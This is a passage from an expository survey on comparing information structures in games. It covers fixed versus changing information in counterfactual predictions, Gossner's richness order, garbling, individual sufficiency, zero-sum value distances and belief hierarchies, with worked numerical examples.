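In a variation of the worker's problem, opting in pays θ + 1 − 2ω, where θ is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one. The shifter ω is independent of the state and of the worker's signal, and its range includes every value from 0 to 1. If the worker believes the good state has probability p, opting in has an expected payoff of 2p − 1 + 1 − 2ω = 2(p − ω), so she opts in if p is above ω and stays out if it is below. The share of workers who stay out at a given ω is therefore the share whose belief is at most ω, and these shares across all values of ω give the whole cumulative distribution of beliefs.

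The analyst needs no data on the state for this. If all workers had a signal that is right three times in four, none would stay out at values of ω below 1/4, half would stay out between 1/4 and 3/4, and all would stay out above 3/4. If they had the signal that reveals the state half the time, a quarter would stay out below 1/2 and three-quarters above it. A single value of ω, such as 0.4, is enough to distinguish these two signals, but distinguishing every possible distribution takes a continuous range of values. Once she knows the distribution, the analyst can compute the worker's payoff in any other problem that depends on the same state exactly, rather than only bound it.

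The argument requires the shifter to be unrelated to what workers know. If people who live far from a factory also hear less about it, the share who stay out at each distance reflects both the distance and their lack of information. The argument also relies on having one player and two states, so that a single number captures everything she learns from a signal. In a game, the linked-game theorem still applies if each player's action is a plan for what to do at each value of her shifter, and variation in the shifters tightens the bounds. But the players' beliefs about one another also matter, and the shifters need not reveal all of them.

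### Is it reasonable to hold information fixed?

Applied work usually holds information fixed. An economist who predicts the effect of a tax changes only the tax, and most models of auctions and market entry do the same with information, usually with strong further assumptions about its form. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) also holds information fixed when it predicts how choices respond to changes in observable characteristics. Bergemann and colleagues defend this assumption as a natural benchmark, but add that it should be "regarded with appropriate skepticism", as should the assumption that the distribution of states stays the same. They consider it reasonable to let information vary when players could learn more, or something different, between the observation and the change.

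Predictions that hold information fixed can fail when players pay for their information. Suppose the worker can buy only one signal, which is right three times in four and costs 0.2. At the old payoffs, the signal raises her expected payoff from 0 to 0.25, so she buys it. At the new payoffs, she expects 0.25 from always opting in and 0.375 with the signal, before paying for it. The signal is now worth only 0.125 to her, so she stops buying it and always opts in. An analyst who held her information fixed would have predicted that she opts in at most five times in six.

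Data from the observed game alone usually can't show whether players' information is given or acquired, because Denti and Ravid show that the two assumptions almost always allow the same play. The choice of assumption can still matter for policy. Denti and Ravid consider investors who may attack a distressed bank, and a planner who guards against the worst case. The planner may want to strengthen the bank if she thinks the investors' information is given, but never if she thinks they acquire it.

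With data from both before and after a change, the analyst can test the assumption that information and the prior stay fixed. Given the worker's original outcome, the assumption implies that between 1/2 and 5/6 of workers opt in at the new payoffs. If 40 or 90 per cent did, she would have to reject either the fixed information or the fixed prior. Doval and colleagues apply the test to data on actions alone, for an analyst who sees what each person does in both problems. If the assumption holds, no one who opted in at the old payoffs should stay out at the new ones.

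If the assumption passes the test, the two sets of data together narrow the possible prior probabilities of the good state more than either does alone. Suppose half of the workers opt in at the old payoffs, and the same workers and another quarter opt in at the new ones. The old data imply a prior between 0.25 and 0.75, and the new data imply one between 0.28 and 0.84. If workers have the same information in both cases, the prior must be between 0.34 and 0.72.

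### Letting information change

The linked game also works under weaker assumptions. If information can change in any way, a player's recommendation in one game is not evidence of what she knows in the other. Each obedience condition then has to hold only on average over her recommendations in the other game, and the games share only the prior. If players know at least what they knew before, a player considering a deviation in the counterfactual game still takes both recommendations into account, but in the observed game she knows only that game's recommendation. The worker's payoff is then between 0.375 and 0.625. If both the information and the prior can change freely, any Bayes correlated equilibrium of the counterfactual game is possible, whatever the data.

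In *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, Magnolfi and Roncoroni first let information vary freely when predicting market entry. When they later held it fixed, the predicted ranges were much narrower. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* reports that predictions from Bayes correlated equilibrium can be too wide to be useful when nothing restricts how information and the choice of equilibrium respond to a policy.

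Holding information fixed is especially useful for comparing two policies. The worker earns between 0.375 and 0.4375 if the gain from opting in is 0.25, and between 0.4 and 0.475 if it is 0.3. The ranges overlap, but she is always better off with 0.3, because with the same information she could repeat her choices and earn more. To see this, an analyst has to link both policies to the observed game and compare them under each possible information structure, rather than compute the two ranges separately. In the entry game, fixed information alone is not enough to rank a loss of 0.4 from entering above a loss of 0.6, since some structures have equilibria in which the firms do better with the larger loss. With the observed outcome added, the smaller loss ranks higher, because surplus is then 1.6 with the smaller loss and 1.4 with the larger.

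Assuming that information stays fixed sometimes adds little to a prediction. Bergemann and colleagues simulate a first-price auction with two bidders, whose values are independent and equally likely to be any of 0, 1/9, 2/9, ..., 1. The data come from the equilibrium and information that give the seller the lowest possible revenue. A reserve price of 5/9 then guarantees the seller more revenue than before, whatever the bidders know and whichever equilibrium they play. This guarantee is almost the same whether information is fixed or free to vary, because the information structure that minimises revenue hardly changes with the reserve price. The highest possible revenue, however, is considerably higher if information can vary.

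Sometimes the change being studied is a change in information, so only the prior can carry over. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers a prosecutor who knows that a court convicts 40 per cent of defendants, but not how many are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If earlier prosecutors presented evidence to win as many convictions as possible, half of those convicted were guilty and none of those acquitted were, so 20 per cent of defendants are guilty. If they wanted as few convictions as possible, everyone convicted was guilty and so were half of those acquitted, so 70 per cent of defendants are guilty.

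The new prosecutor controls everything the judge will learn, so what the judge knew in earlier cases no longer matters. Her safest plan is to design for the case where 20 per cent of defendants are guilty, recommending conviction for every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. This secures convictions in 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of cases at worst, and in 77.5 per cent if 70 per cent of defendants are guilty. The plan works because there are only two states, and the possible priors can be ranked from worst to best for the prosecutor. Rosenthal shows that with two actions and more than two states there is no single worst prior, and no signal guarantees the prosecutor as many convictions as the court's past record.

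## Which information structures are equivalent in every game?

To predict play in one changed game, an analyst can merge any signals that lead to the same actions in both the original game and the changed one. To substitute one information structure for another in every game, she needs the two to have the same set of equilibrium outcomes whatever the payoffs. For a single decision maker, by Blackwell's theorem, this holds when the structures give the same distribution of beliefs about the state. That condition is not sufficient when there are several players.

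When a signal that is right three times in four is drawn twice, a single decision maker who knows how many draws were good gains nothing from also knowing their order. In the investment game, if both players hear the report together, knowing the order makes another outcome possible. The order carries no information about the state, but the players can use it as a shared coin toss. The draws disagree 6/16 of the time. The players then think the two states are equally likely, and each wants to do what the other does. If they know the order, they can invest when the good draw came first and stay out when it came second. Overall, both then invest half the time and neither invests the other half, which is the same outcome as A's. They can't produce this outcome if they know only the count. They invest together 5/16 of the time if they always stay out after a split and 11/16 if they always invest.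 If they randomise after a split, one of them invests alone 3/16 of the time.

It also matters who observes the draws. If each player privately observes two draws that are independent of the other player's given the state, knowing the order of the draws makes no difference in any game.

More information can also make players worse off. In *Comparison of Oracles*, Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025) describe two bands that must each choose to perform today or tomorrow. A storm will come on one of the two days, with equal probability. On the dry day, a band earns $2.6 million if it performs alone and $1 million if both perform. On the stormy day, it loses $100,000 if it performs alone and $300,000 if both perform. If neither band knows when the storm is coming, in one equilibrium they choose different days and each earns $1.25 million on average. If a forecaster tells them both, they both perform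 on the dry day, because each prefers it whatever the other does, and each earns $1 million. Both would be better off if they could agree to ignore the forecast and choose different days, but the band with the stormy day would then gain by switching.

If only one band knows the forecast, it earns $1.8 million on average and the other earns $450,000. If the second band also learns the forecast, its profit more than doubles and the first band's falls by $800,000. A single decision maker never loses from information because she can ignore it and nobody else reacts to her having it.

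### Reproducing another structure's signals

Gossner's *Comparison of Information Structures* (2000) therefore compares whole sets of equilibria. It deals first with games that have no uncertain state, where signals only help players coordinate. A structure I is *richer* than J if, in every game, players with I's signals can reach every correlated equilibrium distribution that players with J's signals can reach. Any equilibrium payoffs the players can get with J are then also possible with I.

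According to the main theorem, I is richer than J exactly when J is *faithfully reproducible* from I. This means that, without communicating, each player can turn their own signal into a new one so that the new signals have the same joint distribution as in J, and then has no reason to look back at the old one. When the state is uncertain, Brooks and colleagues call this relation a coordinated individual garbling. They prove the theorem for games with finitely many actions.

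One direction is straightforward. If players can reproduce J faithfully, they can generate its signals and then play any equilibrium of the game with J. No player gains by also using her original signal, because it gives her no further information about the state or what the others will do.

For the other direction, Brooks and colleagues construct a game for each structure J in which every player reports a signal, and a report is optimal only for a player who holds exactly the beliefs that go with it. The method can be shown with one player and two states. Suppose the signal s₁ gives θ₁ a probability of 3/4. The player can report s₁ alone, add a side bet that pays 1/4 if the state is θ₁ and loses 3/4 if it is θ₂, or take the opposite side of that bet. If her belief in θ₁ is p, the first bet is worth p − 3/4 and the second 3/4 − p, so one of them is profitable unless p is exactly 3/4. With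 several players, the side bets also depend on what the others report. If players with the signals of I can all report without side bets in equilibrium, and their reports have the distribution of J, then their beliefs must match those in J, and they have reproduced J faithfully. In Gossner's own proof, players state their beliefs and are paid by a logarithmic rule, under which a player who gives zero probability to what happens loses an infinite amount.

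Merging B's signal "good" with "heads", and "bad" with "tails", gives A, but the merge is not faithful, because a player whose merged signal is "good" would still like to know whether it came from the revealing signal or the coin. The theorem therefore implies that some game has an equilibrium outcome that A allows and B does not, and the investment game with a charge of 1/4 is an example. Players in A can't generate B's signals either, so neither structure is richer than the other.

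### Garbling in both directions

Two structures are equivalent in every game if each is richer than the other. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2013), in *Garbling of signals and outcome equivalence*, show that two structures have the same Bayes Nash equilibrium outcomes in every game if and only if each is an *independent garbling* of the other, meaning that the players can turn either structure into the other by separately transforming their own signals. This test is simpler because it needs no separate faithfulness requirement, which garbling in both directions guarantees. If players lost something useful when they turned I into J, they could not recover it when they turned J back into I.

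Brooks and colleagues add a procedure for checking equivalence, which merges, for each player, all signals that lead to the same beliefs about the state and the other players' signals. One round is enough, because if two of a player's signals lead to different beliefs, they still do after another player's signals are merged. Two structures are equivalent in every game exactly when their merged versions are the same up to the names of the signals. This explains the difference between the two reports above. A player who privately sees a good draw and then a bad one has the same beliefs as if she had seen them in the opposite order, so the two signals merge. If the report is public, she also knows which order the other player has heard, so the two signals stay separate.

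By the same test, A is equivalent to A with a private coin for each player, but not to A with a public coin. An analyst may want to ignore the difference a public coin makes, since players may have found some other way to coordinate. Lehrer and colleagues therefore also study two solution concepts that allow for coordination, each with its own kind of garbling.

In an *agent normal-form correlated equilibrium*, a mediator who does not know the players' signals draws an action for every signal each player could have. Each player learns only the action for the signal she has. The matching transformation is a *coordinated garbling*, in which players still transform their own signals but may use a shared random number. This differs from the coordinated individual garbling of Brooks and colleagues, in which players randomise separately. For example, suppose both players start with C, which reveals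 the state. If each separately reverses her signal a quarter of the time, the result is an independent garbling. When the state is good, both new signals are "good" with probability 9/16, both are "bad" with probability 1/16, and they differ with probability 6/16. If a shared random number instead tells both players when to reverse their signals, C becomes A, in which the signals always match and, when the state is good, are both "good" with probability 3/4.

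In a *belief-invariant Bayesian solution*, the mediator sees all the players' signals and can base recommendations on them, but no player may learn anything about the others' signals from her recommendation. The corresponding transformation of signals is a *non-communicating garbling*. It can depend on all the signals, as long as the probability of each player's new signal depends only on her own old one.

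Suppose two players each privately toss a fair coin, and the state consists of both results. A mediator who sees both coins gives each player a new signal, 0 or 1. The two signals differ if both coins show heads and match otherwise. The mediator chooses player 1's signal by another fair toss and then sets player 2's to fit. Each player's new signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the coins show, so she learns nothing from it about the other's coin.

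Players could not produce these signals on their own, even with a shared random number. Once they know the number, each has one choice for heads and one for tails. To agree in the three cases that require it, player 1's choice for heads must equal player 2's for tails, which must equal player 1's for tails, which must equal player 2's for heads. But then they also agree when both coins show heads, where the rule requires them to differ. So they fail in at least one of the four cases and succeed at most three-quarters of the time. In a game where both players get 1 if their actions fit the rule and 0 otherwise, their expected payoff is at most 3/4 with the coins alone and 1 with the mediator's signals added.

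| Solution concept | Structures are equivalent if each is | Example of an equivalent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes Nash equilibrium | an independent garbling of the other | A, and A with a private coin for each player |
| Agent normal-form correlated equilibrium | a coordinated garbling of the other | No information, and a public coin (D) |
| Belief-invariant Bayesian solution | a non-communicating garbling of the other | Private coins, and private coins with the mediator's signals |

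Each concept also treats all the pairs in the rows above it as equivalent, but the concepts above it do not treat the pair in its own row as equivalent.

*Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (2010), an earlier paper by the same three authors, asks a narrower question about games in which all players receive the same payoff. It ranks one structure above another if the highest payoff that players can reach with it is at least as high in every such game. Shared random numbers don't raise this maximum, because the average payoff over the possible numbers can't exceed the payoff for the best one, and players could act as if that number had come up. For a class of team problems, *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) proves that one structure is more informative than another exactly when the other is a garbling of it, with randomness that the players may share.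 So a structure can rank above another for teams even though some games with conflicting interests have outcomes that only the lower-ranked structure allows. For example, C is better than A for any team, but players in C can never make the shared mistakes that players in A make in the investment game.

### Better informed players have fewer obedient outcomes

Information affects outcomes in two ways. It lets players do things they couldn't do before, such as investing only in the good state, and it makes them unwilling to do other things, such as investing on the toss of a coin after the government introduces a charge. Gossner's order combines the two effects, so the set of outcomes under B neither contains the set under A nor is contained in it. Bergemann and Morris isolate the second effect by asking what can happen when players have at least the information in a given structure, because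 the extra information can supply any new possibilities.

Their condition is called *individual sufficiency*. A structure S is individually sufficient for T if there is a way to draw the signals of both together, with the right distribution for each, so that a player who knows her own signal in S learns nothing more from her signal in T about the state or the other players' signals in S. In symbols,

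Pr(tᵢ | sᵢ, s₋ᵢ, θ) = Pr(tᵢ | sᵢ) for every player i.

By the theorem, S is individually sufficient for T if and only if, in every base game, each Bayes correlated equilibrium outcome possible when players know at least S is also possible when they know at least T. With one player, S is individually sufficient for T exactly when T is a garbling of S.

To see why the condition is sufficient, take an outcome that players with at least the information in S are willing to produce. Each player wants to take her recommended action when she knows it and her signal sᵢ. Now suppose she also sees tᵢ, drawn so that it depends on everything else only through sᵢ. She learns nothing new from tᵢ, so she still wants to take that action. If she then forgets sᵢ, the action is still best on average, because it was best for every value of sᵢ she might have had. Players who know only their recommendations and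 their signals in T will therefore follow their recommendations too.

In the investment game without a charge, consider only outcomes in which both players always act alike. The probability that their action matches the state can be as high as 1 whatever they know to begin with, but the lowest possible value depends on how much they know:

| Players know at least | Lowest probability that play matches the state |
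|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| A | 0.694 |
| B | 0.725 |
| C | 1 |

The figure for A comes from the case where the public signal is good, so the state is good with probability 3/4. Play matches the state least often if the players never invest in the bad state and sometimes fail to invest in the good one. Let m be the probability, given the signal, that the state is good and they stay out. A player who hears that both should stay out would gain 0.9 by investing alone in the good state and lose 1.1 in the bad one, so she obeys only if 0.9m is at most 1.1 × 1/4. Hence m is at most 11/36, and play matches the state with probability at least 25/36. For B, play always matches when the players learn the state and matches at least 45 per cent of the time when they see only the coin, for an average of at least 0.725.

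A is a garbling of B, so B is individually sufficient for A, even though neither is richer in Gossner's sense. With the charge, players who have exactly A invest half the time, and players who know at least B would refuse to invest on the toss of a coin. But an analyst who says that players know *at least* A allows that they may know B, so her set of outcomes includes investing a quarter of the time.

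Bergemann and Morris (2014), in *The Comparison of Information Structures in Games*, show that the same order also ranks structures by what players can do. If S is individually sufficient for T, players with S can produce any pattern of behaviour that players with T can, provided a mediator may coordinate them without telling any of them anything new about the state or the others' signals. Having more information in this sense always expands the set of feasible behaviour, but less of that behaviour is optimal for the players.

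If two structures are individually sufficient for each other, they have the same Bayes correlated equilibrium outcomes in every game, so an analyst who always allows for extra information can use either. This relation is broader than all those in the table of solution concepts, because the device that links the two sets of signals may depend on the state. For example, in the earlier structure, the state is 0 if the players' signals are equal and 1 if they differ, so neither player learns anything from her own signal. This structure and no information are individually sufficient for each other. Yet in the game where players earn 1 for matching in state 0 or differing in state 1, they can always earn 1 with the signals but only 1/2 on average without them. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) moves such coordinating signals from the information structure into the solution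 concept.

### When one player's gain is the other's loss

In two-player zero-sum games, better information never hurts the player who has it. All equilibria give the same payoffs, so each information structure u and payoff function g determine a single value, val(u, g), which is player 1's expected payoff in equilibrium. In *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021) call two structures equivalent if they give the same value in every zero-sum game.

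They consider only zero-sum games, partly because comparing equilibrium payoffs across all games would be trivial. The distance between two structures is the largest difference in value between them in any zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1. With two equally likely states, the largest possible distance is 1, which is the distance between the structure in which only player 1 knows the state and the one in which only player 2 does. In a game where player 1 wins 1 for guessing the state correctly and loses 1 for guessing wrong, she can expect 1 with the first structure and 0 with the second.

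To compute the distance, write q.u for the structure that results from garbling player 1's signals in u, and u.q for the result of garbling player 2's. Then player 1 does at least as well with u as with v in every zero-sum game if and only if there are garblings with

q₁.u = v.q₂.

In words, making player 1's information worse in u can produce the same structure as making player 2's information worse in v. Garbling player 1's signals can only lower the value, and garbling player 2's can only raise it. So if the equation holds, val(u, g) ≥ val(q₁.u, g) = val(v.q₂, g) ≥ val(v, g). If no garblings satisfy it, the most that player 1 could lose by having u instead of v equals the smallest possible sum of absolute differences in probability between q₁.u and v.q₂. Marcin Pęski proved the criterion in 2008 for structures with finitely many signals, and the 2021 paper extends it to countably many.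 Equivalence requires the criterion to hold in both directions, so it takes four garblings, the two above and two more with u.q₃ = q₄.v.

The structure whose two signals reveal the state only when combined passes this test when compared with no information. If player 1 discards her signal, player 2's signal is a coin toss unrelated to the state, which player 2 could have tossed herself. The same is true with the roles reversed. So the signals are worth nothing in any zero-sum game, although they double the players' payoffs in the common-interest game above. Gensbittel and colleagues prove more generally that new information matters in zero-sum games only if it is valuable to at least one player individually.

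It still matters what a player knows about her opponent's information. Gensbittel, Peski and Renault (2019), in *The Large Space of Information Structures*, give an example with two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses the row, and the table shows her winnings:

| | Left, blue state | Right, blue state | Left, red state | Right, red state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3/5 |
| Bottom | −3/5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

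If both players know the state, player 1 chooses top in blue and bottom in red, and the value is 0. If only player 1 knows it, she chooses bottom in blue and top in red, and the average payoff is (1 − 3/5)/2 = 1/5 whatever player 2 chooses. With a third structure, the value is 1/10, and player 1 must choose top after one signal and bottom after another, even though after either signal she thinks that the states are equally likely and that player 2 thinks so too.

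The differences between information structures shrink as a single decision maker learns more, but they need not shrink when there are two players. The 2021 paper constructs an infinite sequence of structures in which each gives both players one more signal than the last, yet any two are at least some fixed distance apart. No finite list of structures can therefore approximate all the others, even for zero-sum games alone.

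### Two forecasters with different knowledge

The structures compared so far specify everything the players know. Lagziel and colleagues instead hold the players' private information fixed and compare outsiders, called *oracles*, who can make public announcements. An oracle can distinguish some states but not others, and can choose any announcement policy that its knowledge allows. One oracle *dominates* another if, in every game and for every policy of the second, the first has a policy that leads to the same set of equilibrium outcomes. The definition requires the same set, not a larger one, because an oracle can't choose which equilibrium the players will settle on, and the extra equilibria may be bad.

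The full version of their example has four equally likely states. The storm comes today in n₁ and n₂, and tomorrow in s₁ and s₂. Band 1 can't tell n₁ from s₂, or n₂ from s₁. Band 2 can't tell n₂ from s₂, but recognises the other two states. Forecaster 1 recognises n₂ and s₂, but can't tell n₁ from s₁. Forecaster 2 knows only the day of the storm.

If the forecasters can't randomise, forecaster 2 can either say nothing or name the day, in which case both bands learn the state. Forecaster 1 can achieve the same by announcing everything it knows, because the bands' own information supplies the rest. It can also announce only whether the state is one of n₁ and s₁ or one of n₂ and s₂. Band 1 then knows the state, while band 2 learns nothing and still doesn't know the state half the time. Forecaster 2 can't produce this outcome. For announcements without randomness, the authors prove that one oracle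 dominates another if and only if it can always reproduce the beliefs that the other's announcements create in all players at once, given what each already knows.

Forecaster 1 loses this advantage if announcements can be random. Suppose forecaster 2 says "storm today" with probability 3/4 when it is true and 1/4 when it is not. Band 1 then thinks n₁ three times as likely as s₂, or n₂ three times as likely as s₁, depending on what it knew before. Band 2, if it could not tell n₂ from s₂, thinks n₂ three times as likely. Forecaster 1 would need an announcement with the same effects. Because forecaster 1 can't tell n₁ from s₁, it must be equally likely to make the announcement in both. To give band 1 the right beliefs, the announcement has to be three times as likely in n₂ as in s₁, and three times as likely in n₁ as in s₂. But then it is nine times as likely in n₂ as in s₂, so band 2 would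 think n₂ nine times as likely as s₂, instead of three times.

In this example, the players' information links all the states together, because band 1 confuses n₁ with s₂, band 2 confuses s₂ with n₂, and band 1 confuses n₂ with s₁. When the states are linked like this, and with random announcements, one oracle dominates another only if it can distinguish every pair of states that the other can. Neither forecaster meets this condition. Two oracles can therefore dominate each other only if they know exactly the same things. The condition is more complicated when the players' information splits the states into separate groups, so that everyone always knows which group the true state is in and knows that the others know. A companion paper covers that case.

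### How similar the players' signals are

An order can also cover only some games and some equilibria. Basak and colleagues look for a measure of similarity between players' information that predicts whether they can act alike. The earlier bank-run example shows that correlation is the wrong measure, since it can rise while a depositor with a middling signal becomes less sure that the other will run. Basak and colleagues' order, *concentration along the diagonal*, compares structures in which each player's own signal has the same distribution and all players are in symmetric positions. Structure A ranks above structure B if, whatever signal a player receives, she thinks any given other player is at least as likely under A as under B to have the same signal, and no more likely to have any particular different one.

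For example, suppose there are three equally likely signals. If signals are independent, each player thinks another player has each signal with probability 1/3. The structure ranks higher if each player instead thinks another player has the same signal as they do with probability 1/2, and each of the other two with probability 1/4. Suppose that in some equilibrium under independence, players act on two of the three signals. Under the second structure, a player who acts thinks another player will act with probability 3/4 instead of 2/3, and a player who does not act thinks so with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3. If players are more willing to act when others do, they still want to do what they did before.

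The main theorem concerns coordination games with two actions, in which a player's gain from acting depends on her own signal and rises linearly with the number of others who act. Structure A ranks at least as high as structure B if and only if, in every such game, each symmetric pure-strategy equilibrium under B is also an equilibrium under A. A second theorem uses a weaker order, which also counts signals as similar if they are close in value. It applies to games with a common uncertain state, and to equilibria in which players act when their signals are high enough. In congestion games, where players prefer to avoid one another, more similarity removes symmetric equilibria instead of adding them.

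Two structures that each rank at least as high as the other must match for every pair of players, but they can differ for larger groups. Suppose three players each see their own fair coin toss. The coins might be independent, or they might be linked so that the number of heads is always even. Any two of the coins are independent in both cases, so the two structures have the same symmetric pure equilibria in all the games of the main theorem, where a player cares only about the expected number of others who act. Now suppose that acting is worthwhile only if both of the others also act, and that players act on heads. A player who sees heads expects both others to act with probability 1/4 if the coins are independent, and with probability zero if they are linked. Basak and colleagues propose a stronger version of the order for games in which the gain from acting is not linear in the number of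 others who act.

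## Do beliefs about beliefs determine how players behave?

Comparing information structures signal by signal relies on labels, such as "heads" or "middling", that are specific to one model. Players' beliefs about the state, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs about the state, do not depend on these labels. If these beliefs determined how players behave, a modeller could describe any information structure in terms of the state alone, and two structures that induced the same beliefs at every level, with the same probabilities, would be equivalent in every game.

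### Belief hierarchies

A player's *first-order belief* is the probability she assigns to each state. Her second-order belief is a joint distribution over the state and the other players' first-order beliefs, her third-order belief also covers their second-order beliefs, and so on. The whole sequence is her *belief hierarchy*.

For example, suppose two players each see a private draw of the signal that is right three times in four, and the draws are independent given the state. A player who sees the good signal believes in the good state with probability 3/4. She thinks that the other player has the same belief with probability 5/8, and that with probability 3/8 the other player's belief in the good state is only 1/4. If the draw were public, as in A, her first-order belief would be the same, but she would be sure that the other player shared it, so the two hierarchies differ from the second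 order on.

Harsanyi thought that this endless sequence had held back the theory of incomplete information, because nobody could write it down. He instead let a signal determine a belief about the state and the other players' signals, from which we can work out every level. In *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985), Mertens and Zamir formally modeled the hierarchies themselves. Their *universal type space* contains every hierarchy whose levels are consistent with one another. Each hierarchy corresponds to exactly one belief about the state and the others' hierarchies, so a hierarchy can serve as a signal.

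Replacing every signal in an information structure with its hierarchy merges any signals of one player that carry the same hierarchy. Such signals are called *redundant*. Heads and tails in B are redundant because, after either, both players think the states are equally likely, both are sure that the other thinks so, and so on. Merging them removes the coin, so players who learn nothing about the state can no longer invest together exactly half the time, and B loses the equilibrium that matches A.

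Other redundant signals can have effects that no coin can reproduce, so they matter even if one dismisses this example because players will always find a coin somewhere.

### Signals that are informative only together

In a structure from earlier sections, the state depended on whether two players' signals were equal. If the signals and the state are written as +1 or −1, the state is the product of the two signals. Neither player learns anything about the state from her own signal, so each always thinks the two states are equally likely. Each is also certain that the other thinks so, and so on at every order. Their belief hierarchies are therefore the same as those of players with no signals.

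Each player chooses a, b or a safe action that always pays 3/4. Choosing a or b pays 1 if both players choose the same one of these in state +1, or if one chooses a and the other b in state −1. Otherwise it pays 0. If both players choose a after seeing the signal +1 and b after seeing −1, they choose the same action exactly when their signals are equal, which is when the state is +1. Both earn 1 for certain, so this is an equilibrium.

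Without signals, a player who chooses a succeeds in state +1 if the other chooses a, and in state −1 if the other chooses b. Since the other player's choice can't depend on the state, the probability of success is half the probability that the other chooses a or b, which is at most 1/2. The same is true of b. The safe action gives a higher expected payoff whatever the other player does, so in the only equilibrium both players choose it. A public coin toss doesn't change this, because the states are still equally likely whatever the result.

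The example is a variant of one in Ely and Pęski's *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability* (2006), where success has a payoff of 1, failure −10 and the safe action 0. They stress that the product signals differ from an ordinary coordinating device such as a coin. A coin can add Nash equilibria but not correlated equilibria, because the definition of correlated equilibrium already allows for coins. The product signals add correlated equilibria too, because they link the players' actions to the state. Players who commonly know the two states to be equally likely therefore need not choose the safe action, although an analyst who took hierarchies to be a complete description would conclude that they must.

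One response is to enrich the hierarchies. Ely and Pęski ask what each player would believe about the state if she learned the other player's signal. With the product signals, she would be certain of +1 half the time and of −1 the other half. With no signals, she would still think the states equally likely. They build hierarchies from these conditional beliefs, starting with what each player expects her conditional belief to be, then what she believes about the other's expectations, and so on. For two players, they prove that two signals allow the same *rationalizable* actions in every game if and only if they carry the same enriched hierarchy. An action is rationalizable if it survives when we repeatedly delete every action that is not a best reply to some belief about the others' remaining actions. Seeing +1 and seeing −1 carry the same enriched hierarchy, so they allow the same rationalizable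 actions in every game.

### Allowing the correlation in the solution concept

Ordinary hierarchies can be sufficient to determine how players behave if the definition of reasonable play is more permissive. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, change what a player may believe about the others as actions are deleted. Her beliefs about the state and the others' signals must be those her own signal implies, and she must expect the others to choose only actions that have not yet been deleted. Within these limits, she may think another player's action is correlated with the state, even if the model gives that player no information about it. *Interim independent rationalizability* rules this out by requiring that another player's action depend only on his own signal.

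With no signals in the game above, a player may now believe that the other will choose a in state +1 and b in state −1. Given this belief, the player expects a payoff of 1 from a, so a survives, and b survives by the same argument. All three actions survive, as they do with the product signals.

Dekel and colleagues give an example with weaker signals. Two players each receive one of two signals. The signals match with probability 2/3 in one state and differ with probability 2/3 in the other. Player 1 chooses between a safe payoff of 3/5 and a risky action that pays 1 if player 2 goes left in the first state or right in the second. Player 2 is indifferent between all outcomes. If player 1 thinks that player 2 uses his signal to choose a direction, the risky action can pay 2/3 on average, so it is rationalizable in the independent version. Without signals, it pays 1/2 on average in that version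 and is not rationalizable. In the correlated version, it is rationalizable with or without signals.

Signals with the same belief hierarchy have the same correlated-rationalizable actions in every game. The proof follows the rounds in which players eliminate actions that are not best responses. In the first round, a player may believe anything about the others' actions in each state, so which of her actions survive depends only on her first-order belief, which is her belief about the state. In the second round, it depends on her joint belief about the state and the others' surviving actions. Those actions depend only on the others' first-order beliefs, so her second-order belief is enough to determine which of her own actions survive. The same argument applies to every later round. Conversely, for any two different hierarchies, there is a game in which their correlated-rationalizable actions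 differ.

Rationalizability gives a set of actions for each signal, without probabilities, and so it does not describe outcomes. The corresponding equilibrium concept is *belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium*. It differs from the belief-invariant Bayesian solution of the previous section in that the mediator also knows the state. A player must still learn nothing new from her recommendation:

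Pr(aᵢ | s, θ) = Pr(aᵢ | sᵢ) for every player i.

In the product game without signals, the mediator can toss a fair coin to choose between a and b for player 1, then recommend the same action to player 2 in state +1 and the other in state −1. Each player is equally likely to hear a or b in either state, so neither learns anything about the state, but both earn 1 by obeying.

| Product game | No signals | Product signals |
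|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff in a Bayes Nash equilibrium | 3/4 | 1 |
| Highest payoff in a belief-invariant equilibrium | 1 | 1 |
| Actions left by independent rationalizability | safe | a, b, safe |
| Actions left by correlated rationalizability | a, b, safe | a, b, safe |

*A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* proves in general that belief-invariant outcomes depend only on the joint distribution of the state and the players' belief hierarchies. They are the outcomes an analyst should expect if she knows this distribution but not which coordinating signals the players have. If we add each player's recommended action to her signal, following the recommendations is a Bayes Nash equilibrium. Every hierarchy stays the same because a player's recommendation gives her no new information about the state or the other players' original signals.

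This concept still excludes much of what Bayes correlated equilibrium allows. If players in the investment game have no information and always choose the same action, Bayes correlated equilibrium allows that action to match the state with any probability from 0.45 to 1. Belief invariance requires them to invest equally often in both states, so the probability must be 1/2.

### Keeping redundant signals in the model

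A modeller who wants to use Bayes Nash equilibrium can keep the redundant signals and ask what they stand for. *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information* (Liu, 2009) shows that, under a mild condition, a structure with redundant signals amounts to one without them in which players are uncertain about more than the original state. In the product example, suppose the analyst adds a second unknown, c, equal to whatever player 1 observes, such as the colour of a card. Player 1 knows c, and player 2 knows only whether c and the state have the same sign. Each player's two signals now carry different beliefs about the pair (θ, c), so they are no longer redundant. If we ignore c, we recover the original hierarchies. On this view, redundant signals indicate that the analyst has left out something the players are uncertain about, even though it does not affect their payoffs.

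Liu (2015), in *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information*, proves that every structure of a standard kind, in which each player can distinguish some situations but not others, splits in exactly one way into a structure without redundant signals and an "individually uninformative" correlating device. In B, the first part reveals the state half the time and otherwise gives no information, and the device is the public coin. In the product example, the first part contains no information, and the device is the pair of signals. A has no device because its two signals lead to different beliefs.

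Whether belief hierarchies are enough to predict behavior depends on whether the analyst can rule out a correlating device. If she can, as might be the case in a laboratory experiment, Bayes Nash equilibrium without redundant signals gives the sharper prediction. If she can't, belief-invariant equilibrium covers every possibility.

### Agreement up to the hundredth order

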